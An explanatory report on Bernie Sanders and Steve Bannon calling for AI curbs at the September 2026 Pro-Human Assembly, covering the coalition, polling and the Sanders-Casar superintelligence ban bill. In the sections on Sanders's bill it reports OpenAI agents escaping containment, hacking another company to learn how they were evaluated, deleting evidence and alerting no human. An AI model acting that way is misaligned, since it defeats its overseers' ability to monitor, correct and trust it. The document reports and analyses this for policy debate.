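# Sanders and Bannon on regulating AI at the September 2026 Pro-Human Assembly

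## The Pro-Human Assembly and the week it took place

The Pro-Human Assembly was an all-day event about artificial intelligence in Washington on Tuesday, September 15, 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, organized it. Two speakers made headlines because they came from opposite ends of American politics: Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont and a leader of the progressive left, and Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser to President Donald Trump who now hosts a right-wing podcast. Both attacked the power of AI companies and called for restrictions, but they wanted different restrictions and nearly opposite things on China. In the public radio story *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, Javaid and Huo (2026) called their policy proposals "far apart".

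Several hundred people attended, according to a New York Times figure cited in *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). The organizers wanted to press Congress to move faster on AI and had invited people who seldom appear on the same program. *美国左右翼罕见同台* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, listed among the confirmed participants Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, Liz Shuler, president of the labor federation AFL-CIO, and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) adds the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, religious leaders from several denominations, and child-safety advocates, including parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to AI chatbots. Both lists come from previews, so they show who was expected to attend. The announced topics were how to keep humans in control of AI, prevent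 the concentration of power, protect human experience and autonomy, and hold AI companies responsible.

Sanders spoke first and Bannon followed, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026). Several headlines described the two men as "sharing" a stage, which was true only in that they used it in turn. The New York Times had reported the day before that they would appear separately, according to a summary in One News Page's *Sanders and Bannon call for AI curbs at pro-human summit* (2026). Curi quotes both speeches and describes no exchange between the speakers. Their disagreement therefore has to be inferred from the two speeches and from what each man has said on other days, because neither had to answer the other's objections in front of the audience.

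A few terms recur in both men's proposals. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability across most mental tasks, although the bill Sanders announced in September defines it more broadly. A pause is a temporary halt to developing more advanced AI. Sanders wants a pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Data centers are buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI. Export controls are government limits on selling goods or technology abroad, and in this dispute they mainly concern advanced computer chips and China.

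### The two speakers

Sanders twice ran for the Democratic presidential nomination, and his supporters are voters on the progressive left who distrust large corporations and the very rich. Much of his criticism of AI has concerned jobs, the distribution of income and corporate power. In his Guardian op-ed *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Sanders traced his work on AI to his post as ranking member (the senior minority-party member) of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. In February 2026 he spoke at Stanford University after a series of meetings with technology executives in California. Gambino reported in *‘Slow this thing down’* that Sanders told the audience Congress and the public had "not a clue" about the scale and speed of what was coming, and that he wanted policymakers to "slow this thing down".

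Sanders' demands grew more specific over the summer. In August he wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asking them to pause AI development and warning that lawmakers would otherwise step in. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) published parts of the letter. On September 3 he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) placed him with the "doomers", people who worry that very advanced AI could cause a literal apocalypse, and noted that other critics see such talk as another form of hype for the industry. The Guardian op-ed had already raised the fear that a superintelligent AI could take control of the planet from humans.

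Bannon holds no office. He was executive chairman of Breitbart News, a right-wing news site, then chief strategist in Trump's first-term White House, and he now hosts the *War Room* podcast. His audience is MAGA, the right-wing populist movement named after Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again". He had taken up AI by March 2026 at the latest, when he endorsed the institute's declaration of principles (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). The institute also lists him as an initial signatory of a separate statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

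Bannon's position on AI puts him at odds with President Trump, whom he has long supported. He has criticized Trump's approach but blamed technology companies for the president's unwillingness to regulate, according to Reuters' *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026). This lets him attack the policy while still treating Trump as someone he can win over.

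### The Future of Life Institute and its declaration

The Future of Life Institute dates from 2014 and has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. Its stated purpose is to steer powerful technologies toward benefiting life and away from extreme, large-scale risks. Anthony Aguirre is its president and chief executive, and the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder, is its chair. Most reporters call the institute an "advocacy group", which fits its recent conduct better than its own term, "think tank". In February 2026 it launched an advertising campaign for AI regulation in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with a budget of up to $8 million.

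The assembly grew out of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute and its allies had issued six months earlier, on March 4. Participants wrote the declaration over several in-person workshops, and the coalition then met in New Orleans to ratify it. An online version, the Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026), has the heading "New Orleans, Jan 26-28, 2026".

The declaration has a preamble and 33 principles, though AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counted 34. The institute wrote the preamble itself, and in it warns against a "race to replace" humans in their jobs, their relationships and finally their decisions. Signing does not commit a person to all of this, because the institute's copy, the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, states above the principles that the signatories agree with their "spirit". Bannon's signature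 is therefore good evidence of his general position on AI but weak evidence of his view on any single clause.

The principles fall under five headings, and some are much more concrete than others:

- **Keeping humans in charge.** Powerful systems need an off-switch. Developers must not design AI that can copy itself, improve itself without human involvement, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Where it is not obvious that people could control a highly autonomous system, an independent body should review it before development begins.
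- **Avoiding concentration of power.** There should be no AI monopolies and no government bailouts for AI companies, and the economic gains should reach people broadly.
- **Protecting the human experience.** Companies should test chatbots before release, as drug makers test drugs, for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts. They should label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work.
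- **Human agency and liberty.** AI systems should never have legal personhood, and people should be able to see, correct and delete their personal data.
- **Responsibility and accountability.** Developers should be liable for defects and for inadequate safety controls. Executives should face criminal penalties if they are responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited systems aimed at children.

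The clause on superintelligence, under the first heading, would prohibit development until there is both a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". The bill that Sanders and Casar announced would make the ban permanent, so Sanders had gone further than the coalition whose event he addressed.

The declaration's 33 principles don't mention China, chip exports or data centers, and they don't specify whether Congress or the president should put them into force. Sanders and Bannon disagree on these points, and the declaration would probably have lost some signatures if it had taken a position on them.

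The signatories are unusually varied. The organizations include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the consumer group Public Citizen. Among the individuals are the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Barack Obama. Some endorsed with reservations. The Project Liberty Institute, for example, attached a note that the provisions on liability and on keeping AI markets competitive would need more work before they could become policy.

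Bannon is second on the list of individual endorsers, after Bengio. In March, Hardin named Progressive Democrats of America, a group from Sanders's wing of politics, among the principal endorsers, but not Sanders himself. Sanders's own events are better evidence of his link to the institute, since he invited Tegmark to brief senators in the week of the assembly.

The institute also commissioned a poll that suggests the principles are popular. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), an online survey of 1,004 likely voters on February 19 and 20, respondents chose between two general approaches to AI. About 80% preferred human control, strong oversight and corporate accountability, and 10% preferred fast development with light rules. Majorities of 2024 Kamala Harris voters (89%) and Trump voters (73%) chose the first approach. Separately, 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence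 until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and 9% disagreed.

These figures need some discounting because the survey's sponsor was campaigning for one of the two answers. That answer also bundled human control with child protection, privacy and company liability, so a respondent who cared about only one of these had a reason to pick it. Still, wording alone does not easily explain the gap between 80% and 10%. The more useful finding is that the two parties' voters agreed, which suggests that Sanders and Bannon could each take this message to their own followers without much risk.

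### The days before the assembly

The meeting came at the end of a tense week for the AI industry. In the week of September 7, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation. Reuters quoted one of his reasons, that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon was describing his colleagues' beliefs, not giving evidence that they are right, but he was speaking from inside one of the leading companies when public alarm was already growing. AI agents belonging to OpenAI had also recently hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source software, without a human directing them.

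Over the weekend of September 12 and 13, leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the three companies Sanders had written to, called for a slowdown in AI development so that the technology would stay under human control. NPR attributed the calls to the warnings from insiders and to concern about the spread of data centers and the growing influence of AI. A slowdown is less strict than the pause Sanders had asked for in August, since a company can slow down and still build more advanced systems.

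The politicians with the power to act were not persuaded. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, was already under pressure from other lawmakers to pass AI safeguards. He supported some guardrails but held that the companies should police safety themselves, and he told CNN that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. On Sunday, September 13, Trump called the companies' warnings exaggerated. He told reporters that the country was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it there, "because whoever wins AI, wins". He did not rule out regulation ("we can put guardrails, we can do this and that"), but he complained that "negative forces" were raising the matter when they should not be. His answer was awkward for both of Tuesday's speakers, who were about to make requests of him.

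On Monday, AI-related stocks fell around the world. By Tuesday morning, the usual positions had partly reversed. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (2026) described AI chief executives calling for a slowdown while the president wanted acceleration. Congress was acting on one narrow issue, the energy costs of data centers, and the House was due to vote on a bill about them as early as that day.

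Sanders had scheduled a Senate briefing for Wednesday, September 16, the day after the assembly, on what he called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. The progressive news site Common Dreams listed three experts for it: Tegmark, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and Ajeya Cotra, a safety researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Stan reported that on the same day Elizabeth Warren, the Democratic senator from Massachusetts, came out in favor of a pause on advanced AI.

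## What Sanders and Bannon agreed on, and how reporters described it

Bannon, who spoke second, said Sanders had done "a great job of summarizing the risk", according to Shepard and Birnbaum's Bloomberg article, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (2026). He added that the two had "a quite different opinion of the president" but were trying to rise above partisanship. Sanders had already made a similar appeal by calling AI regulation "as American as apple pie", Curi reported. Bannon praised Sanders's account of the danger but not his remedies, and most of their agreement was also limited to the danger.

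### Where the speeches overlapped

Sanders and Bannon were closest on the power of the people who run AI companies. Sanders said that nearly all decisions about developing AI had come from "a handful of the richest people in the world". Bannon accused the chief executives of wanting to "socialize all the risk with the American people", including through bailouts, while keeping "all the upside". Both broadly want the public to have more say over the industry, but their measures differ. Sanders challenged the executives to stop opposing candidates who favor strict rules by funding super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections. Bannon's complaint about bailouts matches a principle in the declaration he signed in March.

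Sanders could point to a recent congressional primary in which the super PAC Leading the Future spent roughly $8 million trying to defeat Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who campaigned on AI safety. *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*, published by Straight Arrow News, cites Politico for the spending figure. Bores lost. The organizers gave him a place on the assembly's program, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* the day before the event.

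Stan, citing Reuters, reports that Sanders told the audience AI could "eliminate tens of millions of jobs" and make it harder for young people to start working. Bannon's statements about jobs come from other days. In May he told Axios that he had been warning people around Trump about job losses, and on his podcast that spring he said Silicon Valley did "not care about the little guy". Both men see AI as a threat to workers, but Bannon proposes nothing for them in the September 15 remarks that Curi and Shepard and Birnbaum quote.

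The diagnosis needs some caution. In a report released in the fall of 2025, Sanders had given a more exact number, "up to 97 million jobs in 10 years". LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* points out that the key source for that number was ChatGPT, which Sanders's staff had asked to go through federal job descriptions and estimate which occupations were easiest to replace. A number produced that way is a guess about which jobs sound automatable, and it is weak evidence of how many people employers will dismiss.

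Sanders and Bannon agree more closely on human control. Sanders warned that AI smarter than people would "escape human control with potentially catastrophic consequences". Bannon, while discussing how hard it would be to write a law, spoke of "the bottomless pit abyss of the downside". They agree on the problem and the goal, and they have backed similar measures. Sanders is sponsoring a ban on superintelligence, and Bannon has signed a statement calling for a prohibition. But neither Curi nor Shepard and Birnbaum report that Bannon endorsed Sanders's bill.

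Both men also found the AI companies' offer to slow down inadequate. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had made the offer in an essay over the weekend, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly endorsed it. Amodei's two main reasons were that AI was getting better at improving itself and that OpenAI's agents had gone undetected during the Hugging Face hack in July. Sanders welcomed the pledges as "a start" but said "it's not enough", adding that a driver heading for a cliff should do more than ease off the gas. He wanted to hold the executives to their promise and go beyond it. Bannon gave them no credit for making it, and said in a statement to Axios on September 14 that the "Oligarchs" were "finally being forced to admit they've lied from the beginning" about the dangers.

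Finally, both men agreed that Washington is too slow, but their widest disagreement is over who should act. Sanders said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties, a failure it could correct, and called Trump's ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing". Bannon prefers executive action because he sees lawmaking as inherently slow, and said a law would be "enormously complicated and take a while". They were both right that Congress would not act soon. The House was due to leave Washington that Thursday and return only after the November elections, and Shepard and Birnbaum rated the odds of any AI proposal passing by the end of the year as slim.

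### One word, two theories

Both men call the owners and heads of the largest technology companies "oligarchs". At the assembly, only Bannon used the word, saying that Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". Sanders made the same charge there in his remarks about "the richest people in the world", and he had often used the word in the preceding months. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reported that on April 16 he joined the leaders of many of the country's biggest unions to attack "AI oligarchs", naming Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Larry Ellison. When he announced his superintelligence bill on September 3, he said the future of humanity could not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

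Sanders's usage reflects an economic theory. In his Wall Street Journal op-ed *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, he wrote that the same four billionaires were investing in AI and robotics "to expand their own wealth and power". He said the industry had spent more than $185 million to keep the government from acting. On this view, the problem is how much a few people own, and it would remain under any president.

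Bannon's version focuses on who has got into the White House. He often calls technology executives "broligarchs", and he has compared their appearance at Trump's last inauguration to Japan's 1945 surrender on the battleship *Missouri*, with Trump as the general accepting it, except that he says the executives never surrendered. "They're inside the wire," he told the New York Times in 2025. His argument implies that a strong president should turn on them. Straight Arrow News similarly contrasts Bannon with Greg Casar, Sanders's partner on the superintelligence bill. In its account, Casar would break up concentrated power through laws and regulators, while Bannon would concentrate power in the president and use it against the industry.

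Other conservatives have also come to use the word "oligarchs", but for different reasons. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a columnist who had fought Sanders over health care and the Green New Deal shared Sanders's alarm about "unaccountable tech oligarchs". The columnist's grievance came from years of opposing what conservatives call Big Tech censorship. The shared vocabulary can therefore unite people who are angry at the same companies for quite different reasons. That helps to attract an audience but is less useful for drafting a law.

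### "Bernie to Bannon"

The alliance had a name well before the assembly. In late April 2026, Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's chair, called it "the Bernie to Bannon coalition". He said the phrase was a joke he shared with his wife, and that he had watched the coalition emerge over the previous five months, since roughly the end of 2025. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) quoted him at a meeting of American and Chinese researchers that Sanders had convened. The phrase was awkward there because the meeting was meant to promote cooperation with China, and Bannon wants to cut China off.

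Earlier signs had appeared that spring, starting with the March declaration. In April, Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". Later that month, CleanTechnica published *What Do Steve Bannon & Bernie Sanders Have In Common?* (2026). By mid-May, the label had appeared in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026). Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told the magazine that many Americans were "not convinced they're going to be the winners" from AI, and that they were judging by the last 20 years of technology.

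Tegmark and Cumming both speak for the organization that later put Sanders and Bannon on one program, so the phrase is partly a campaign's description of itself. Better evidence for a broad backlash comes from people with no national campaign behind them. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) describes Bart and Amy Snyder, farmers in Wolcott, Indiana, who started a campaign to unseat three county officials for supporting a data center planned 300 yards from their home. In Boise, Idaho, musician Jack Gardner and his wife Cathryn, a schoolteacher, started a group calling for AI legislation after he found that AI had made songs with copyrighted music. None of the four had been politically active before. The newspaper placed them in a movement whose politics range from Bannon's to Sanders's.

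### What the public thinks

Several polls from the first half of 2026 point the same way. The figures that advocates quote most come from a Quinnipiac University survey published by late April. Sanders summarized it in his op-ed as follows:

| View | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good | 55% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 70% |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 74% |
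| Oppose new data centers in their own community | 65% |
| The people and organizations leading AI development represent their interests | 5% |

Sanders paraphrased the results and picked ones that suited his case, but two of them appear elsewhere. Straight Arrow News gives the 74% figure, and CleanTechnica quotes the university's own summary, in which seven in ten expected AI to cut jobs and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. According to the same summary, Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it got worse.

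An NBC survey from about the same time found milder feelings. Respondents' general impression of AI was positive for 26% and negative for 46%, and the rest were neutral or unsure. Neither set of figures is broken down by party. The best evidence on views by party is still the institute's own February poll, in which majorities of both parties' voters favored strong oversight.

When people tell a pollster that the government should do more, they aren't choosing among a superintelligence ban, a testing requirement and a rule about chatbots for children. The public's priorities may also differ from those of the two speakers. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk lowest among their possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships. The finding is more believable because a group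 with that mission had reason to hope for the opposite result. It is inconvenient for Sanders and Bannon, who agreed most fully at the assembly about machines escaping human control.

### Previews and reports

Much of the coverage that described the two men as united appeared before either had spoken. Reuters wrote on September 14 that they would "together" call for restrictions, and that concern about harm to humans was uniting two political adversaries. CBS News called them "unlikely bedfellows" in a headline shortly after noon on the day of the assembly. Reporters could tell from the program, the men's earlier statements and some interviews that both wanted restrictions on AI, but not whether they would agree on anything more specific in their speeches.

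In her Axios preview of the assembly, Curi described Sanders, Bannon and Jacob Coxon as joining forces for "human-controlled" AI. She based the preview on Bannon's written statement and interviews with two other speakers, and ended by warning that it was "far from settled" whether such alliances would lead to policy. Her report on the afternoon of the assembly gave stronger evidence for that doubt. She contrasted Sanders's request for a treaty with China with Bannon's demand to "quarantine" AI from the Chinese Communist Party, and concluded that the speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what those safeguards should be.

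The accounts written afterward still differed in emphasis. Javaid and Huo, writing for NPR, judged the policy proposals far apart. In *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*, published by Scripps News that evening, Barrett (2026) led instead with the two men's shared beliefs that unchecked AI is dangerous and that Washington is moving too slowly. On September 17, The Next Web ran Stan's article under a headline in which the two "unite on AI", but the article also covers their disagreement, with one section on Sanders's treaty and another on Bannon's executive action. Stan's account was secondhand, drawn from Reuters, including its film of Sanders's remarks, and from the New York Times.

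These accounts don't really conflict on the facts. Scripps compared what the two men feared, and NPR compared what they proposed. But the headlines about unity blurred a difference between the men. Sanders said "hit the brakes" about stopping the development of advanced AI, and both Scripps and The Next Web applied the image to the pair. Bannon also wants tougher restrictions, but he told the assembly that cutting off China should come before domestic regulation. Shepard and Birnbaum avoided the problem by calling the men "unlikely allies" in their second paragraph and explaining the split between Congress and the president in their third. Theirs is probably the best single account of the agreement, and Curi's is probably the best account of its limits.

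### Whether the coalition can hold

The fullest skeptical analysis, *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, appeared in the newsletter Understanding AI in the spring, before the assembly. It argues that opponents of the AI industry disagree about what the threat is. Some fear extinction, while others think talk of extinction is the industry's own advertising. Brian Merchant, who writes about AI and labor, told the newsletter that Sanders's remarks on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". The distrust is mutual. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, went to a joint protest in Britain in February and complained of "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" that he did not want to support.

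These disputes are in or near the left half of the coalition and don't yet involve Bannon's side. They have already extended to elections. In a Democratic primary in North Carolina, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a super PAC led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson backed the incumbent, Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won.

The groups also want different things, and some of their demands are easy to meet separately. A town that defeats a data center may lose interest in AI once the developer goes elsewhere. Unions have won limits on AI in their contracts, but Merchant doubted that the head of the AFL-CIO could say clearly what national AI policy should be. The safety movement has a clear demand, a pause, but only about 200 people came to its largest American protest, in San Francisco on March 21. Even there, the organizer, Michaël Trazzi, had kept the details of a pause vague so that more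 people could support it. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which does not mention China, takes much the same approach on a larger scale.

Politicians have been cautious as well. Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's call for AI executives to stop building machines that humans cannot control. Only one answered directly, according to its August article *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). In September, Elizabeth Warren backed a pause, which was a gain for Sanders, but she comes from his own wing of politics. Bannon has a bigger difficulty because Trump, the leader of his side, dismissed the existential fears about AI as "a hoax" on September 14.

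The organizers argue, however, that the parties can agree on concrete harms even while they disagree about superintelligence. Tegmark's example in April was chatbots that hurt young people. He told Sanders's meeting that it "makes absolutely no sense" to say that "we must legalize this kind of evil for profit because China". Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after interacting with a chatbot, told Axios before the assembly that she hoped both parties would see AI as a central issue in the midterm elections. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, thought that politicians who gave safety as much weight as innovation could change the course of the election, and would then "have to do something about it".

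Child safety is probably the organizers' best case. Attorneys general from 44 states endorsed a 2024 bill to create a commission on preventing the use of AI to exploit children, and protecting children comes first in the White House's proposed framework for AI. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican senator from Missouri, has called it the most immediate issue. But it is the part of the program where support from Sanders and Bannon is least necessary, and a law on chatbots for teenagers would not regulate the development of superintelligence.

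The backlash against AI has so far been more effective at blocking measures than at passing them. In 2024, SAG-AFTRA joined AI safety advocates in supporting a California safety bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip from a larger bill a measure that would have kept states from regulating AI, which Ted Cruz of Texas had championed. Senators could vote that way for different reasons, since they only had to agree on opposing one clause. Sanders and Bannon are asking for something harder, because a ban or an executive order has to specify which companies must stop doing what, and who will enforce it.

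## Sanders's proposals: a superintelligence ban, worker protections and a public share of AI wealth

Sanders wants to ban AI systems that he thinks people could not control, protect workers whom AI might replace, and give the public half the stock of the largest AI companies. At the assembly on September 15, he spoke mainly about the ban. In the remarks Stan quotes, he called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and warned that AI could wipe out "entire professions". The worker protections come from an October 2025 Senate committee report, and the stock proposal comes from a bill he introduced in June 2026.

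He had given his reasons for a ban more fully on September 3, the day he and Greg Casar announced it. His essay *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026) opens with messages that OpenAI's agents sent one another during the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI had given the agents extremely difficult tasks, some of them perhaps impossible, and had meant to keep them off the internet, but more than 1,000 got online. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages and broke into another company's computers to find out how they were being evaluated. They also deleted evidence of what they had done, and none of them alerted a human.

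His office's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, adds that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. It also says that Meta and OpenAI had promised to stop development if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders presents the bill as a way to hold the companies to those commitments.

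The incident is good evidence that a leading company can lose track of its own agents, but much weaker evidence that AI could overpower humanity, since these agents were trying to cheat on a test. Sanders also emphasizes the messages, such as "Sacrifice final now". They are unsettling, but language models learn from human writing and can produce dramatic phrases without anything like a human writer's motives.

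### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit

When Sanders spoke at the assembly, only a one-page summary of the bill was public. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defined superintelligence as any system that met either of two criteria. The first covered systems that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covered systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

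The performance test had become stricter by the time the two men introduced the bill, S. 5493, on September 23. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system now has to outperform humans in most domains or tasks. AI that only matched competent people at a wide range of work would have met the summary's definition, but it doesn't meet the bill's.

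The bill also restricts systems that fall short of superintelligence. Its three main restrictions are easy to confuse:

| Restriction | Which systems it covers | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban | Systems that beat people at most mental tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Building or deploying them, permanently |
| Precursor ban | Systems with any one of six listed traits that "could lead to" superintelligence | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying them, even inside a company |
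| Pause | Systems whose training takes 10^25 or more operations | Further development until a new federal department has staff and rules |

The precursor ban has received less attention than the other two, although it may be the broadest. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first trait on the list, the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds an AI's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions, or help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign, but Reason quotes the bill directly and Roll Call also describes a ban.

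The pause uses a simpler test, the number of arithmetic operations a company's computers perform while training a system. The threshold is 10^25, or ten trillion trillion. A regulator could check the number against the company's records without having to decide how clever the system is. The pause would begin at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so a slow confirmation process or a dispute over the department's budget could prolong it by years.

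### Model review and penalties

The new department would be a cabinet-level agency with an advisory board of AI experts. A company would have to submit a plan before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would also need a charter, a federal license to operate. The department would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their existence and supervise both the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

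Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the incident that Sanders relies on most, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal safety exercise, before a public release was in question. Reviewing the company's plans might have helped. Continuous monitoring might also have helped if the department's inspectors could notice in hours what OpenAI missed for nearly two weeks, which would require very good access to the companies' computers.

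People who violated the pause or the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves a company or revokes its right to do business. Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. An engineer who kept training a model despite suspecting it had one of the six traits could therefore risk prosecution, even without intending to build anything illegal.

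Some employees of the companies the bill would restrain support it. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, who thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz, speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. These few endorsements don't show how common their view is among their colleagues.

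### Whether the ban would already cover a leading model

In its November 9, 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. This test gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is the share of projects on which judges find the AI's work at least as good as the human professional's.

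On that evidence, Fable 5.2 does not meet the performance test in the introduced bill, which requires a system to do better than people at most tasks. Fable 5.2 matched or beat the professional on 41.3% of the projects. That figure includes ties, so the share on which it beat the professional may be lower.

The September 3 summary used a looser definition. It counted ties, through the phrase "match or exceed", and required a "broad range" of tasks instead of a majority. A prosecutor could have argued that two in five professional projects was broad enough. Sanders and Casar may therefore have taken today's best models out of the definition when they changed the wording for the bill.

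They may not stay out for long. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's table lists scores of about 21% for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5. Even a score above 50% would not automatically make a model superintelligence under the bill, because freelance projects are only one part of human mental work. The index also compares AI with professionals in each kind of work, and a model would look far stronger beside an average adult, who cannot draw up architectural plans or edit a film. Unless the law specifies which people and which tasks count, the companies and the department will have a strong incentive to pick the tests that suit them.

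The danger test is even harder to apply. A score on freelance work can't show whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and nobody could safely test that directly. The department would have to judge from smaller tests of hacking, deception and planning.

The precursor ban gives a different result because a single trait is enough to trigger it. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that, as of August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. That figure predates Fable 5.2 and describes Anthropic's systems together, but a newer, stronger model is unlikely to be less capable of this work. In November the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks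 about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of that acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Reason.

One could dispute whether this "greatly" accelerates research. But as Reason observes, the trait also includes automating research, and the bill's sponsors said in a September 23 press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". They also said that these models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another of the six traits. Under the bill, then, Fable 5.2 is probably not superintelligence but is still illegal as a precursor.

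That goes further than the word "pause" suggests, because a company can resume paused work once the rules exist but would not be allowed to possess a prohibited precursor. Anthropic would have to remove the trait or give up the model. Removing the trait might be impossible without making the model worse at ordinary programming, because AI research is largely programming.

### Objections to the ban, and the sponsors' replies

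The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long called for AI regulation, opposed the bill on the day Sanders and Casar announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) agreed that the country needs an AI agency and may need a pause, even one lasting several years. But he objected to a permanent ban that the United States would impose on itself alone, which he called "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He also thought the proposal was naive about how hard it is to measure AI against people, and too focused on hypothetical dangers at the expense of current ones.

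Marcus was responding to the September 3 summary, so his complaint about measurement applies a little less to the stricter definition in the bill, but his main objection still applies in full. He recommended instead wording by Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's president. It would let developers build systems of greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy once they had shown "with high assurance" to a capable independent authority that they could control them. This would give companies a reason to solve the safety problem, whereas under a permanent ban, a company that solved it would still have to persuade Congress to repeal the law.

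Brendan Steinhauser had a similar reservation. He heads the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that takes the risks of superintelligence seriously, and he told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for pushing Congress to act but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Such opposition is more damaging than the industry's because Marcus and Steinhauser both want the government to act.

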